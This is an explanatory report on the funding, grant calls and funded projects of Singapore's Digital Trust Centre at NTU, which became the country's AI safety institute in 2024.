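# Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and state funding for trustworthy AI research

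## Who funds research in Singapore and how the Digital Trust Centre began

The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) is Singapore's national research centre for trust technologies, which are tools that protect privacy, prove identity or check that a digital system behaves as its maker claims. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) hosts the centre. Its funding comes from two government bodies, the National Research Foundation (NRF), which plans and funds public research nationwide, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates the digital and media sectors. The centre has also been Singapore's AI safety institute since May 2024, a role that neither the responsible minister nor the two funders mentioned when they promised the money in 2021 or launched the centre in 2022.

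### The funders and the university

The NRF, a department within the Prime Minister's Office, was set up on 1 January 2006. It describes its role as setting the national direction for research and development, funding strategic programmes and building up research talent. It supports a Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council. In *RIE2025 Press Conference*, Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister and chairman of the NRF, said the council's members lead universities, research bodies and companies around the world. The prime minister chaired the council meeting that settled the plan that funds the DTC, so decisions about research budgets are made close to the top of government.

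IMDA is a statutory board, an agency that Parliament creates by law and a ministry oversees. It has to grow the digital economy by training people, strengthening firms and building infrastructure. It also regulates telecommunications and media, and oversees data protection through the Personal Data Protection Commission. IMDA's press release launching the DTC, *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), describes the agency's regulatory work as protecting consumers "while fostering a pro-business environment". The DTC has to serve IMDA's aims as both promoter and regulator.

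NTU is a public university that the government corporatised in 2006, along with the National University of Singapore. It runs its own affairs as a company but still receives state money. Public funds support around 90% of the roughly 6,000 doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at Singapore's autonomous universities, according to NRF's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report*. A research centre at NTU can therefore draw on publicly funded students as well as its own grant.

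### Five-year plans and the route the money takes

Singapore has planned its public research in five-year blocks since 1991, when it set up a National Science and Technology Board and issued its first National Technology Plan. The early plans aimed to build a base of scientists and engineers who could move the economy into more advanced industries. According to NRF's *RIE Ecosystem*, the government added "innovation and enterprise" to the strategy in 2010 because it wanted more of the research to end up in products and companies. The plans have been called Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plans ever since. The budgets below, in Singapore dollars, come from NRF's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*.

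| Plan | Years | Budget (S$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| National Technology Plan 1995 | 1991–1995 | 2 |
| Science & Technology Plan 2000 | 1996–2000 | 4 |
| Science & Technology Plan 2005 | 2001–2005 | 6 |
| Science & Technology Plan 2010 | 2006–2010 | 13.5 |
| RIE2015 | 2011–2015 | 16 |
| RIE2020 | 2016–2020 | 19 |
| RIE2025 | 2021–2025 | 28 |
| RIE2030 | 2026–2030 | 37 |

Funding rose most steeply in the plan that began in 2006, the year the NRF was founded. The government has since kept its commitment at about 1% of gross domestic product, so later increases largely follow economic growth.

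The DTC is part of RIE2025, a plan that ran from 1 April 2021 to 31 March 2026. The plan started with S$25 billion and received another S$3 billion in 2024. The government divided the mission-oriented part of the budget into four domains, each led by one or two ministries: manufacturing, trade and connectivity; health; urban sustainability; and "Smart Nation and Digital Economy", which covers AI, quantum technology and digital trust. The digital domain was by far the smallest at the outset, with S$0.6 billion of the S$21.3 billion allotted to particular uses. The remaining S$3.7 billion was a reserve for unforeseen needs, known as White Space. By the end of the plan the government had committed the whole reserve, and the NRF estimates that spending in the digital domain reached about S$2 billion.

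The NRF and its partner agencies divide a plan of this size into *funding initiatives*, each a grant scheme with its own deliverables, criteria and way of judging proposals. An *implementing agency* manages each initiative. NRF's *Smart Nation and Digital Economy* page lists the DTC under IMDA, among the digital initiatives run outside the NRF.

The other entries on that list help explain what the DTC does and doesn't do. The Cyber Security Agency runs the national cybersecurity research programme. The communications ministry's technology office runs a programme against online harms such as misinformation, hate speech and scams. AI Singapore, which dates from 2017, funds AI research and trains AI specialists. IMDA also manages a communications research programme worth close to S$70 million. Each of these touches on trust, but they left room for a new centre to work on sharing data without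 exposing it, verifying identities, and testing whether systems can be trusted. This division of work seems clear, though no official document describes it quite this way.

IMDA supplied part of the money and manages the initiative. It also appointed NTU to establish the centre, according to *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, a news report on the website of the Economic Development Board (the agency that attracts foreign investment). The centre then distributes some of the money through competitions open to researchers from other Singaporean institutions. Funding under the national plan may therefore pass through NRF, IMDA and the DTC at NTU before it reaches a project team at another university.

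### The announcement of July 2021

Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, made the first public commitment on 14 July 2021 at the ATxAI Conference, part of the annual technology event Asia Tech x Singapore. In a release that day, IMDA (2021) put the investment at S$50 million over five years and said that it would bring universities, research institutions and industry together. Neither Teo nor IMDA mentioned a centre or NTU at that point.

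In the release, IMDA gave a commercial reason first. The money would help Singapore meet demand from a global digital trust market that was "expected to grow exponentially" and extend its strength as a "trusted hub" into the digital realm. The "trusted hub" idea is familiar from trade and finance, where Singapore earns much of its income as a reliable intermediary. IMDA gave no figure for the market and no source for the forecast, so its claim is good evidence of the government's hopes but not of actual demand.

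In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, Teo (2021) described a strong digital economy, with Singapore's information and media sector growing by 4.8% in 2020 while the economy as a whole shrank by 5.4%. But she warned that data breaches, hacking and identity theft had become more common, that victims no longer knew whom to trust, and that distrust was spreading to the uses of AI. "A deficit of trust will eventually impede growth," she said, adding that trust was also worth upholding for its own sake.

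Her figures are slightly at odds with her warning, because the sector kept growing while the breaches piled up. Her argument depends on the word "eventually". It is reasonable to expect that people who have been cheated online will use fewer online services, but she offered this as a prediction, without measuring how much business distrust was costing.

Teo named three fields for the new S$50 million: trusted analysis, trusted identity and trusted accreditation. Her examples of existing projects included TradeTrust, which uses blockchain (a shared record that no single party can alter unnoticed) to let governments and businesses exchange trade documents. She discussed AI in a separate part of the speech, which covered guidelines and a planned testing programme for companies.

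### The launch and the centre's four tasks

Teo returned to the same conference on 1 June 2022 and launched the Digital Trust Centre. Professor Lam Kwok Yan, NTU's associate vice-president for strategy and partnerships, became its founding executive director (Biometric Update, *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center*).

By this time the government had an official definition of trust technologies. A footnote to the event organiser's copy of the press release, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022), defines them as technologies that help systems in "privacy, accountability, identity, integrity, fairness, safety, and compliance". This is broad enough to cover both a cryptographic method for pooling hospital records and a statistical test for bias in a program that approves loans. Heng had already listed trust technologies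 among Singapore's research strengths when he presented RIE2025, alongside water membranes, eye research and quantum technology, so by the government's own account the centre was adding to an existing strength.

IMDA gave the centre four tasks:

- to help universities and research institutes do excellent research on trust technologies, with partners at home and abroad;
- to get academics and companies to develop research ideas together until they are ready for the market;
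- to run a sandbox, a controlled setting in which businesses can try the technologies on their problems with sharing data;
- to train 100 people in research and development on digital trust.

Only the training task had a numerical target, 100 people. It is much easier to check whether that target has been met than to agree on whether research has become excellent or a sandbox has achieved its purpose.

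The second task is probably the hardest, judging by the record of Singapore's research system. According to the NRF, public research institutions earned S$18.6 million from licensing inventions in 2023, less than in 2022, and Singapore's universities earned far less this way than Harvard, Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NRF also reports mixed results from an RIE2025 scheme that funded technology ahead of industrial demand. Companies struggled to see how they would benefit from the projects, and public researchers often gave too little weight to what industry needed. That scheme was separate from the DTC, and the NRF published its assessment after the centre had been operating for years. But the DTC's co-development task also requires companies and public researchers to work together, so the same problems could arise.

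In a message on the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page, Lam writes that the centre would train researchers and engineers, fund research at other institutions through a research grant call, and help companies in Singapore adopt the technology through its own engineers and an innovation grant call. The page also lists influencing international standards for digital trust as an aim, which is not among IMDA's four.

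### Four research areas

The centre covers four areas. Three come from the 2021 speech, and the fourth, trusted compute, was added by the launch.

*Trusted analysis* means learning something from sensitive data without exposing the data. For instance, two banks might want to find out whether the same fraudster holds accounts at both, while neither may show the other its customer list. Methods that make this possible are called privacy-enhancing technologies.

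*Trusted identity* covers verifying and authenticating digital identities and assets. The launch report on the EDB site lists its tools as cryptography, biometrics and distributed ledgers such as blockchain. In 2021, Teo had pointed to the difficulty created by the spread of decentralised systems, in which no single authority vouches for everyone.

*Trusted compute* concerns the computers that process data. An earlier version of the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* text describes the problem as one of "distributed architectures and heterogeneous platforms", meaning work spread over many computers of different kinds. If those computers belong to other people, the data's owner needs some way to know that each one ran the right program and that nobody else saw the data.

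*Trusted accreditation* covers ways to test and audit digital products and services, so that customers don't have to rely only on the seller's claims. The Digital Trust Centre's current website adds "including AI fairness" to its description of this area, which is the closest to what an AI safety institute does.

AI had a larger place in the 2022 launch than in the 2021 announcement. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, Teo (2022) said trust was an especially important challenge for AI because even knowledgeable engineers often can't see how an application reaches its output, and because a model trained on unrepresentative data may be biased against part of the population. She called for governance that would make AI easier to use safely, and stressed that it was not meant to inhibit use. That week's news also included A.I. Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit for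 companies. The concerns Teo raised were about opaque and unfair software in ordinary commercial use. She did not mention the risks that models might help someone build a weapon or escape their developers' control, which have since become standard concerns of AI safety institutes.

The first project IMDA announced for the centre was also about data. On launch day, IMDA signed an agreement with a Montreal centre of expertise that supports the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body of which Singapore is a founding member. They agreed to develop privacy-enhancing technologies for organisations that want to use data across borders, with the DTC doing the work for Singapore.

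### From the first grant money to the 2024 role

The grant runs from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2027. It started eighteen months into RIE2025, more than a year after Teo promised five years of funding, and will end eighteen months after RIE2025 closed. The centre is therefore still spending the plan's money in late 2026.

In his message, Lam gives 1 November 2022 as the DTC's launch date, five months after the minister's announcement, but the government's pages, including the NRF's, all use 1 June. He may mean the date the centre began work at the university, a month into its grant.

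On 22 May 2024 IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute, according to the university notice *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (Digital Trust Centre, 2024). IMDA kept the policy work and the dealings with other governments, and the DTC took on the technical work, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. The centre has since reworded its description of itself to say that it leads research in trust technologies, "including AI Safety", and houses the institute. Its original four tasks did not change, including the figure of 100 trainees, and IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* page lists the institute's research areas directly below them.

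## What official statements say about the S$50 million

The two funders announced the S$50 million in IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021), and the sum has not changed since, but the start of the five-year period has. Counted from the announcement, the period would have ended in July 2026, but the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) counts from October 2022. The end date of September 2027 and the average of S$10 million a year are calculated from these figures. Actual spending has probably been uneven, because a new centre spends little while it is still hiring and the DTC held its two grant calls in 2023 and 2024.

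Teo almost certainly announced the same S$50 million grant twice, first in a 2021 speech and again when she launched the centre a year later. The news report on the EDB site presents the launch as the follow-up to the earlier promise. In the speech she called the money "another $50 million", probably meaning that it came on top of earlier trust projects, or on top of a communications research programme that the same two funders had announced that week.

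Some reports also get the currency wrong. Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* gives the sum in US dollars. Its headline and text closely follow a report on the EDB site that uses a plain dollar sign, which in Singapore means the local dollar. Computer Weekly's *Singapore to invest S$50m in ‘digital trust’ capabilities* gives the correct conversion, about US$37 million, so the mistake inflates the grant by about 35%. The Singapore dollar has since risen a little, and at the rate in CNA's *Singapore to invest more than S$1 billion in national AI research plan* (2026), the grant is worth about US$39 million.

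### Who pays, and for what

IMDA and the NRF do not say in any of these statements how much each contributes. The NRF lists IMDA as the agency in charge, but an agency can manage a grant without paying for most of it. In its 2022 release, IMDA described the whole S$50 million as a joint investment under RIE2025, which suggests that both shares count towards the national research budget.

The funders have said just as little about how the centre divides the money. IMDA attached no sums to the four tasks it set in 2022, and Lam gives none for the uses he lists in his message on the Digital Trust Centre site. On the same page, the centre offers companies "research engineering support", in which its engineers build things with them. It therefore pays its own staff as well as awarding grants, and an outsider can't tell which takes more of the money. The grant calls cap what one project may receive,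 but total grant spending can't be estimated from the caps without knowing how many projects won.

The DTC both funds research and does its own. The official statements leave open whether most of the S$50 million went out through the calls, which would make the centre mainly a grant-maker for Singapore's universities, or stayed at NTU, which would make it mainly an NTU laboratory with a national title.

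In February 2026 He Ting Ru, a member of Parliament, asked how the government would divide its S$1 billion plan for AI research between fundamental research, applied research and talent. "We generally do not disclose precise allocations," wrote Teo's ministry, now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026), because it wanted to be free to respond to new opportunities and changing needs. It added that the funds would come under the same governance as similar research programmes.

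The reply was about the AI plan, not the DTC, but its wording is general enough to suggest a usual practice. The reason is fair while the money is unspent, since a ministry that has published a split will find it awkward to move funds later. It is a weaker reason for withholding details of money already paid out, and four of the DTC's five years have passed.

Another member, Gerald Giam, had asked earlier that month what the government expected to spend on its strategies for growth areas and an AI-empowered economy. MDDI (2026) gave no figure and referred him to the coming Budget statement and the Committee of Supply debates, in which Parliament reviews each ministry's spending. A grant of about S$10 million a year may well be too small to be listed separately there.

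### Whether the safety institute got money of its own

The grant was nearly twenty months old when IMDA gave the DTC the AI safety role in May 2024. The available evidence suggests that the DTC got no new money with it. In August 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute's website still listed the 2022 grant, and no other, as funding for the DTC's work. The DTC's home page gave the same sum and start date in November. The centre had updated that page with a testimonial from a recent doctoral graduate and a description of a joint laboratory with the payments company Ant International, so it would probably have mentioned any additional funding there.

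This doesn't show what the institute costs. IMDA presumably pays for its own share of the work, and the S$50 million need not cover any of that. The institute's work has also spread beyond the four tasks of 2022 and now includes studies of emotional dependency on AI and of "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. In October 2026 IMDA published a starter kit for testing AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), which drew partly on the institute's tests, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*.

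If the DTC pays for its share of the safety work from the original grant, it will have less money for the research, sandbox and training that the grant was meant to support. Even spending would have left an estimated S$33 million in May 2024. But the DTC had opened its research competition in 2023 and probably owed some of that money to the winners. How much of the rest has gone to testing AI is unknown.

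The S$50 million is a poor comparison for the budgets of AI safety institutes abroad, because it also funds work on cryptography, digital identity and doctoral training, predates Singapore's own institute by more than a year and a half, and may not cover any of IMDA's part of the work.

None of the statements on the grant promises the centre any funding after September 2027. The obvious source would be RIE2030, the successor to RIE2025. The AI research plan draws on both RIE2025 and RIE2030 and has responsible AI among its priorities, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*. A renewal is therefore plausible, but a research priority does not guarantee money for a particular centre. A gap in funding could affect students, among others. The DTC scholars on the home page hold awards that run from 2022 to 2026, so a student who started on the same terms in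 2024 would need support until 2028, after the present grant has run out.

### The hundred trainees

IMDA's one numerical target was to "nurture 100 R&D talents" over five years, or 20 a year. The target appears as "at least 100 individuals" in the report on the EDB site. In November 2026, with less than a year of the grant left, the Digital Trust Centre's home page still listed the target in nearly the same words and gave no count of people nurtured so far. IMDA's programme page, *Trust Tech*, also lists the target without a result.

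The closest thing to a result is three testimonials from doctoral students on the centre's home page. They show that the scholarships exist and that at least one holder has finished, but not how many others there are, since the centre chose whom to feature. All three students held their awards jointly from the DTC and SCRIPTS, a separate privacy research centre at NTU, so even a full list of trainees could include people trained partly with another programme's money.

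It is also unclear who counts toward the 100 "R&D talents", a phrase IMDA has not defined in any of these announcements. A doctoral graduate in cryptography surely counts, and an engineer who spent a year on a sandbox project probably does, but it's harder to say about a bank employee who took a short course. If short courses count, the centre could reach 100 with a few classes, while producing 100 new doctorates from a grant of this size would be a considerable achievement. The phrase suggests training closer to a doctorate.

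### Money from companies

Two payments companies have joint laboratories with NTU, and the DTC features both as partners. Mastercard (2022) announced its laboratory on 7 December 2022, about two months into the government grant, and Lam co-leads it for the university. Mastercard developed a 12-week cybersecurity course for NTU to teach to students and mid-career professionals. Mastercard and NTU also planned to look for research projects on topics including privacy-enhancing technologies and how quantum computing affects cybersecurity.

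Mastercard did not publish an amount. The government is also involved in the laboratory. Mastercard credited the EDB with "strategic direction" in planning it, and students can take the course through SkillsFuture, the government's adult-training programme. NTU still offers the course on the laboratory's page, above a list of resources that come mostly from Mastercard, such as a cybersecurity toolkit for small businesses and publications from the company's AI group. NTU lists no joint research project there, so there is little public evidence for the research half of the laboratory's work.

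Ant International, which grew out of the Chinese payments group Ant Group, did publish a figure. In its notice of the five-year agreement, NTU said the company would contribute "up to S$20 million" for research on privacy-enhancing technologies. The press release, as reproduced in The Asian Banker's *Ant International and NTU Singapore collaborate on privacy-enhancing technologies* (2024), divides that sum into a firm S$5 million under the agreement, which lasts until July 2029, and a further S$15 million that Ant "intends" to contribute.

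Ant's firm commitment comes to S$1 million a year, a tenth of the DTC's yearly average. If the rest arrives, Ant will contribute S$4 million a year, a substantial addition to government spending in the same field. The agreement is with the university, so its money is separate from the S$50 million. It also runs nearly two years past the end of the government grant, so Ant's funding could outlast the government's unless the government renews the grant.

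### How large the grant is

The fairest domestic comparison is with the communications research programme, which has the same two funders. IMDA's *Singapore to unlock full potential of digital* (2021) puts that programme's funding at close to S$70 million, about 40% more than the DTC's grant. Communications research needs test networks and radio equipment, which may explain some of the gap. Both are mid-sized programmes by Singapore's standards.

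The government invested over S$500 million in public AI research from 2019 to 2023, according to The Straits Times. That is roughly S$100 million a year, or ten times the DTC's average. The centre's grant is less than 0.2% of the total RIE2025 budget. Its size alone is weak evidence of how seriously the government takes trustworthy AI, because testing software for privacy leaks costs much less than building a chip plant or training large models.

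The grant is about 8% of what the government first allotted to the plan's digital domain, but only about 2.5% of what the NRF now estimates the domain has actually spent. Nobody could have predicted that growth in spending from the launch announcements. IMDA and the NRF have stood by the S$50 million figure for five years, which is good evidence of a commitment. Records of individual awards would show what the centre has spent so far and who received it.

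## The two grant calls and the projects they funded

The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) doesn't publish the value of individual grants, but its *Grant Calls* page lists the title and host institution of 17 funded projects. Both grant calls capped the funding for each project, so the 17 projects can have been awarded at most S$26 million in total, just over half of the centre's S$50 million. The calls match the first two tasks that IMDA set in 2022, academic research and joint development with companies, and had quite different rules.

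### The research call of 2023

The first grant call ran from 30 June to 30 August 2023. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *Research Grant Call* page, it was open to Singapore's institutes of higher learning, mainly universities, and to research institutes such as those of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A\*STAR), a government research agency. Applicants didn't need a company partner, though the centre said it wanted projects that would work with industry on sector-wide problems. A winning project could receive up to S$2 million over a maximum of three years. The centre planned to announce the winners on 30 November and start the first projects in December.

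Applicants had to cover five points: how the proposal fitted the centre's aims, what was new about the research, how industry might use it, how it would benefit digital trust, and why it mattered to Singapore. Four of the five concern some kind of usefulness, although the competition had "Research Excellence" in its name. The centre gave no weights for them in the published call, so an outsider can't tell whether a strong proof with no obvious customer would have beaten a modest tool that a bank wanted.

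The S$2 million included 30% for indirect research costs, the overheads that a university charges to a grant for things like buildings and administration. If this is 30% of the direct costs (the salaries, equipment and materials that the project itself uses), a full award leaves S$2 million ÷ 1.3, or about S$1.54 million, for research. If it is 30% of the whole award, S$1.4 million is left.

The published call doesn't make clear which base applies. At least one other state research fund in Singapore uses the first. The Institute for Adult Learning's *Harmonized Grant Agreement*, for research on workforce development, caps indirect costs at 30% "of eligible direct cost". The DTC probably uses the same base, and the figures below are calculated on that assumption.

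### The innovation call of 2024

The second grant call opened on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute. This time a university or research institute could apply only with a company that had a presence in Singapore. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call* page, each team had to start from a "well-defined real-life use case" in which trust was a major concern.

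In its notice of the call, IMDA required every project to have a company as its "Project Sponsor". The title is a little misleading, because the sponsor didn't have to pay anything. It had to contribute staff time and could also contribute equipment or data. It received no money either, because the grant, up to S$1 million for 12 months, could cover only the costs of the university or research institute.

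IMDA gave the deadline as Friday 16 August, and the centre gave it as Monday 19 August. IMDA wrote its notice before the call opened, so the centre probably extended the deadline afterwards.

The timetable was slow for a scheme meant to attract businesses. The centre allowed until mid-October to evaluate proposals and until mid-February 2025 to approve them, so a company had to wait about six months after the deadline for a twelve-month project, keeping the problem and the engineers who would work on it in reserve.

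The criteria for this call no longer included novelty. The centre assessed proposals on their fit with its own aims, the quality of the problem statement, and what a solution would do for the sector if other firms adopted it. It also ruled out research scholarships, though a 12-month grant could hardly have supported a doctoral student anyway. The innovation projects could therefore have contributed to the target of 100 trainees mainly through the staff they hired.

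Besides the money, the centre promised an online directory of experts and at least one networking event before the call, so that companies and academics could find each other. It also offered winners the use of its sandbox and a pool of its engineers with skills in areas such as cloud computing and privacy-preserving technology, both subject to availability. It put no price on the sandbox or the engineers' time, so a project that got a few months of an engineer's time may have received public support worth more than S$1 million.

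| | Research call | Innovation call |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 30 June to 30 August 2023 | 17 June to 19 August 2024 |
| Earliest start | December 2023 | Mid-February 2025 |
| Applicants | Universities and research institutes | The same, each with a company |
| Ceiling per project | S$2 million | S$1 million |
| Longest duration | 3 years | 12 months |
| Ceiling per year | About S$0.67 million | S$1 million |
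| Left after overheads | About S$1.54 million | About S$0.77 million |
| Company's contribution | None required | Staff time; cash optional |
| Projects on the centre's list | 9 | 8 |

Measured per year, the innovation call was half as generous again as the research call.

### Who owns the results

Companies could choose to add cash, and the amount determined who would own the project's intellectual property. The centre referred applicants to clause 10B of its guidelines for the details.

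This gives a company a reason to contribute cash, since lending staff earns it no stated claim. If one company lends two engineers for a year and gives no cash, while another gives S$100,000 and the bare minimum of staff time, the first may well have spent more, but by the published summary the second has the better claim to the results. The value of cash is indisputable, whereas a company has wide discretion in pricing its own engineers' time. The rule is less favourable to a small firm whose main assets are its people and its data.

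Letting companies own the results could work against the centre's stated aim of spreading solutions to the rest of an industry, since a company has little reason to share its software with competitors. The public also pays up to S$1 million per project. But the NRF found in a separate scheme that companies struggled to see what they would gain from joint projects, and ownership is about the clearest gain a funder can offer them. How this worked out depends on how many of the eight companies paid cash, and the centre's list doesn't give that number or name the companies.

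### What the calls asked for

The research call kept the centre's four areas but widened identity to "Trusted Digital ID and Web 3.0". (Web 3.0 is a loose name for online services built on blockchains.) The innovation call had three themes. It merged analysis with compute and changed the identity theme to "Decentralisation and Web 3.0". Applicants could propose other topics in either year, because the centre described its topics as "not limited to" the ones it named.

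For the privacy theme in 2023, the centre listed seven methods and described the shortcomings of most of them. For example, computing on encrypted data was too slow, and techniques for finding the entries that several parties' lists have in common became hard to manage as more parties joined. This was a researcher's agenda, organised by method. In 2024 the centre named six of the seven methods and left teams to propose a problem.

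The compute theme shrank more than its new heading suggests. In 2023 it covered secure areas inside a processor, ways to prove that a distributed system had done a calculation correctly (the centre's example was counting electronic votes), and digital evidence for settling who is liable after a fraud or a failed transaction. The 2024 list included none of them. The identity theme lost its topic on biometrics. The centre asked for ways to analyse blockchain records in both years, and in 2024 it added "in particular, against financial crimes".

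The accreditation theme, the one closest to AI safety, changed the most. In 2023 the centre wanted scientific techniques to test AI models for fairness, explainability, robustness and hallucination (the tendency to produce false statements or fake material). The techniques were to cover both generative models, which produce text or images, and other kinds.

The centre defined a fair system as one that makes the "same decision even if an attribute changes" and has representative training data. The first condition is easily tested, for example by changing only the applicant's sex on a loan application and seeing whether the decision changes. A system could pass this test and still treat women worse if it relied on something correlated with sex, such as occupation. Representative data may help but doesn't guarantee a fix, since the data can accurately reflect past unfairness.

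By 2024 the centre had three groups of AI topics. "Trustworthy AI" covered whether a system works as intended and whether anyone has tampered with it. "Responsible AI" covered what the centre called traditional risks to users and organisations, including fairness and explainability. The new third group, "Safe AI", covered "Frontier AI risks of societal harms and public safety", where frontier AI means the most capable models of the day.

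The heading is broader than the topics under it, which were harmful content, value alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values), disinformation, hallucination, copyright and risks in the supply of data. Most of these are problems of ordinary chatbots. Hallucination had been one of the routine testing problems a year earlier, and copyright is more a legal issue than a public safety one. The centre did not list weapons, hacking or loss of control over a model, but the list was open-ended, so a team could still have proposed work on those.

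In 2024 the centre also shifted its focus from individual models to the products built on them. It asked for ways to limit the "collective failure of AI ecosystem", a concern when hundreds of companies build on the same few models. A flaw in one model would affect every product built on it at once, and testing each product separately might not reveal that they share the flaw.

Neither call had a theme for marking AI-generated content, for instance by hiding a signal in an image that a detector can find later. The nearest topics were digital evidence in 2023 and disinformation in 2024, so an applicant who wanted to work on marking would have had to fit the proposal under another heading. The institute now works on AI-generated content under the name content assurance.

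### The seventeen projects

The centre lists its projects in two separately numbered groups, nine and then eight, without headings. The first group is almost certainly from the research call and the second from the innovation call. A 2026 research paper credits grant DTC-IGC-07 and names the project, which is seventh in the second group, and "IGC" fits "innovation grant call". Several projects in the second group also have an obvious user, judging from their titles, such as preschools or shipping companies, which also fits an innovation call.

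That is the only grant number in the table. The others may well follow the order of the list, but one match isn't enough to infer them. The centre doesn't assign themes, so those in the table come from comparing the titles with the two calls. Some long titles are shortened. I2R and IHPC are A\*STAR's institutes for infocomm research and high performance computing. NUS is the National University of Singapore and SMU is Singapore Management University.

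| Call and number | Project | Closest theme | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research 1 | Use of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies to enable real-life applications for healthcare | Analysis | A\*STAR (I2R) |
| Research 2 | Trusted Decentralised Identities | Identity | SMU |
| Research 3 | Verifiable Computation in the Face of Malicious Adversaries | Compute | NTU |
| Research 4 | Combatting Prejudice in AI | Accreditation | A\*STAR (IHPC) |
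| Research 5 | Trust Verification of the Knowns and Unknowns in Reinforcement Learning | Accreditation | A\*STAR (IHPC) |
| Research 6 | Towards More Trustworthy Generative AI | Accreditation | NTU |
| Research 7 | Evaluating, Detecting, and Mitigating the Risks of Diffusion Models | Accreditation | NTU |
| Research 8 | Real-Time Federated Learning on Data Streams | Analysis | NUS |
| Research 9 | Scalable Evaluation for Trustworthy Explainable AI | Accreditation | NUS |
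| Innovation 1 | Privacy Enhanced Collaborative Learning System for Immunotherapy Patient Selection | Analysis and compute | A\*STAR |
| Innovation 2 | Reassemble Data Before Sharing | Analysis and compute | A\*STAR |
| Innovation 3 | Real-Time De-Identified Incident Monitoring System for Preschools | Analysis and compute | A\*STAR |
| Innovation 4 | Scalable ZKP-Enhanced Protocols for Privacy-Preserving Token Systems | Decentralisation | NTU |
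| Innovation 5 | Federated learning for collaborative ship fuel consumption prediction | Analysis and compute | NTU |
| Innovation 6 | Real-Time Compliant Oracle for Multichain Financial Products | Decentralisation | NUS |
| Innovation 7 (DTC-IGC-07) | Multi-Party Evaluation: Blockchain-Enabled AI Safety and Verification Framework | Accreditation | NUS |
| Innovation 8 | Causality-Aided Systematic Safeguarding of Large Models | Accreditation | SMU |

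Some of the titles use technical terms. Diffusion models are a type of image generator. Federated learning trains one model on several parties' data while each party keeps its data on its own systems. ZKP stands for zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. An oracle is a service that feeds outside information, such as a share price, to a program running on a blockchain.

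AI testing made up a larger share of the projects funded in the first call than in the second. Five of the nine research projects from the first call fall under accreditation, compared with two of the eight innovation projects from the second, even though the second call added "Safe AI" and opened just after the centre became a safety institute.

The rules are probably part of the reason. A hospital that can't share patient records has a current problem that it can describe in a paragraph and lend someone to work on. It is harder to find a company in Singapore with a well-defined frontier safety problem, because few companies there train large models. The titles of the two winning AI projects don't include a sector or user, unlike those about immunotherapy, preschools and ships. But the centre hasn't published the list of applicants, so it may also have received many AI safety proposals and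 rejected most of them.

A\*STAR hosts six of the 17 projects, NTU five, NUS four and SMU two. NTU also hosts the centre that ran the competitions, but its share gives little reason to suspect favouritism, since it is one of the country's two largest research universities. Without the number of applications from each institution, it's impossible to tell whether NTU's researchers had better odds than others.

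### How much of the S$50 million went out as grants

If all nine research projects received the full S$2 million and all eight innovation projects the full S$1 million, the awards would total S$26 million. About S$6 million of that would go to overheads and S$20 million to the research itself. AI testing would account for up to S$12 million, the privacy projects for S$8 million, identity and blockchain for S$4 million and verifiable computation for S$2 million.

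These are upper limits, and actual awards may be well below them. They also depend on the list being complete. The list's introduction still describes both calls as upcoming, so the centre updates the page unevenly and may have left out a late award.

Still, the limits suggest that the centre is at least as much an operating laboratory as a funder of other people's research. At least S$24 million of its money went, or will go, to something other than these 17 projects, presumably its own engineers and researchers, the sandbox, the scholarships and the safety institute's work. Institutions other than NTU can have won at most S$18 million, or 36% of the centre's money. This conclusion would not hold if the centre made other awards that it hasn't listed, or if a large part of the S$24 million went to students and staff elsewhere.

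A three-year research project that began on schedule in December 2023 is due to end in late 2026, and an innovation project that began in mid-February 2025 should have ended in February 2026. The government grant runs until September 2027, which leaves some room for delay. The centre's list doesn't include results, so for now the main public record of what the projects produced is the researchers' own papers.

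### Tracing a grant through acknowledgements

Researchers funded by the DTC credit the NRF and IMDA "under its Trust Tech Funding Initiative" at the end of their papers. A search for that phrase finds work that the centre paid for, at least in part. If a paper also gives a grant number, it can be matched to a particular project.

A paper that credits a grant can be on a very different subject from the project the grant funded. Grant DTC-IGC-07 went to an NUS project on using a blockchain to let several parties evaluate an AI system. One of the papers that credit it, *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is about robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics.

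Robust optimisation means making the best possible plan when some numbers are uncertain. If a factory has 10 hours of machine time and each unit takes 2 hours, it can make 5 units. If each unit might take up to 2.5 hours, the safe plan is 4 units, because 4 × 2.5 = 10. The worst case is obvious here because only one number is uncertain. When many are, a plan has to satisfy infinitely many possible versions of each constraint, so a mathematician has to rewrite the problem as an equivalent one that ordinary software can solve.

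Chen and colleagues had a language model do the rewriting. When it got a practice problem wrong, a language model added a short lesson to a shared set of notes. The system kept the new notes only if the model then solved the problem and still solved a small batch of others. After ten rounds of practice, the notes held eight lessons. With them, accuracy on 64 new problems rose from 87.5% to 97.4%. On 32 problems designed around the model's known mistakes, it rose from 70.8% to 94.8%. The notes also helped two models from other companies.

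This looks like good work, though the test sets are small. It involves no blockchain and no group of parties checking an AI system. Its strongest link to the project is that the researchers used a solver to check the language model's answers, which is a kind of evaluation but still a weak link. An AI safety tally that counted every paper crediting the Trust Tech Funding Initiative would include this one.

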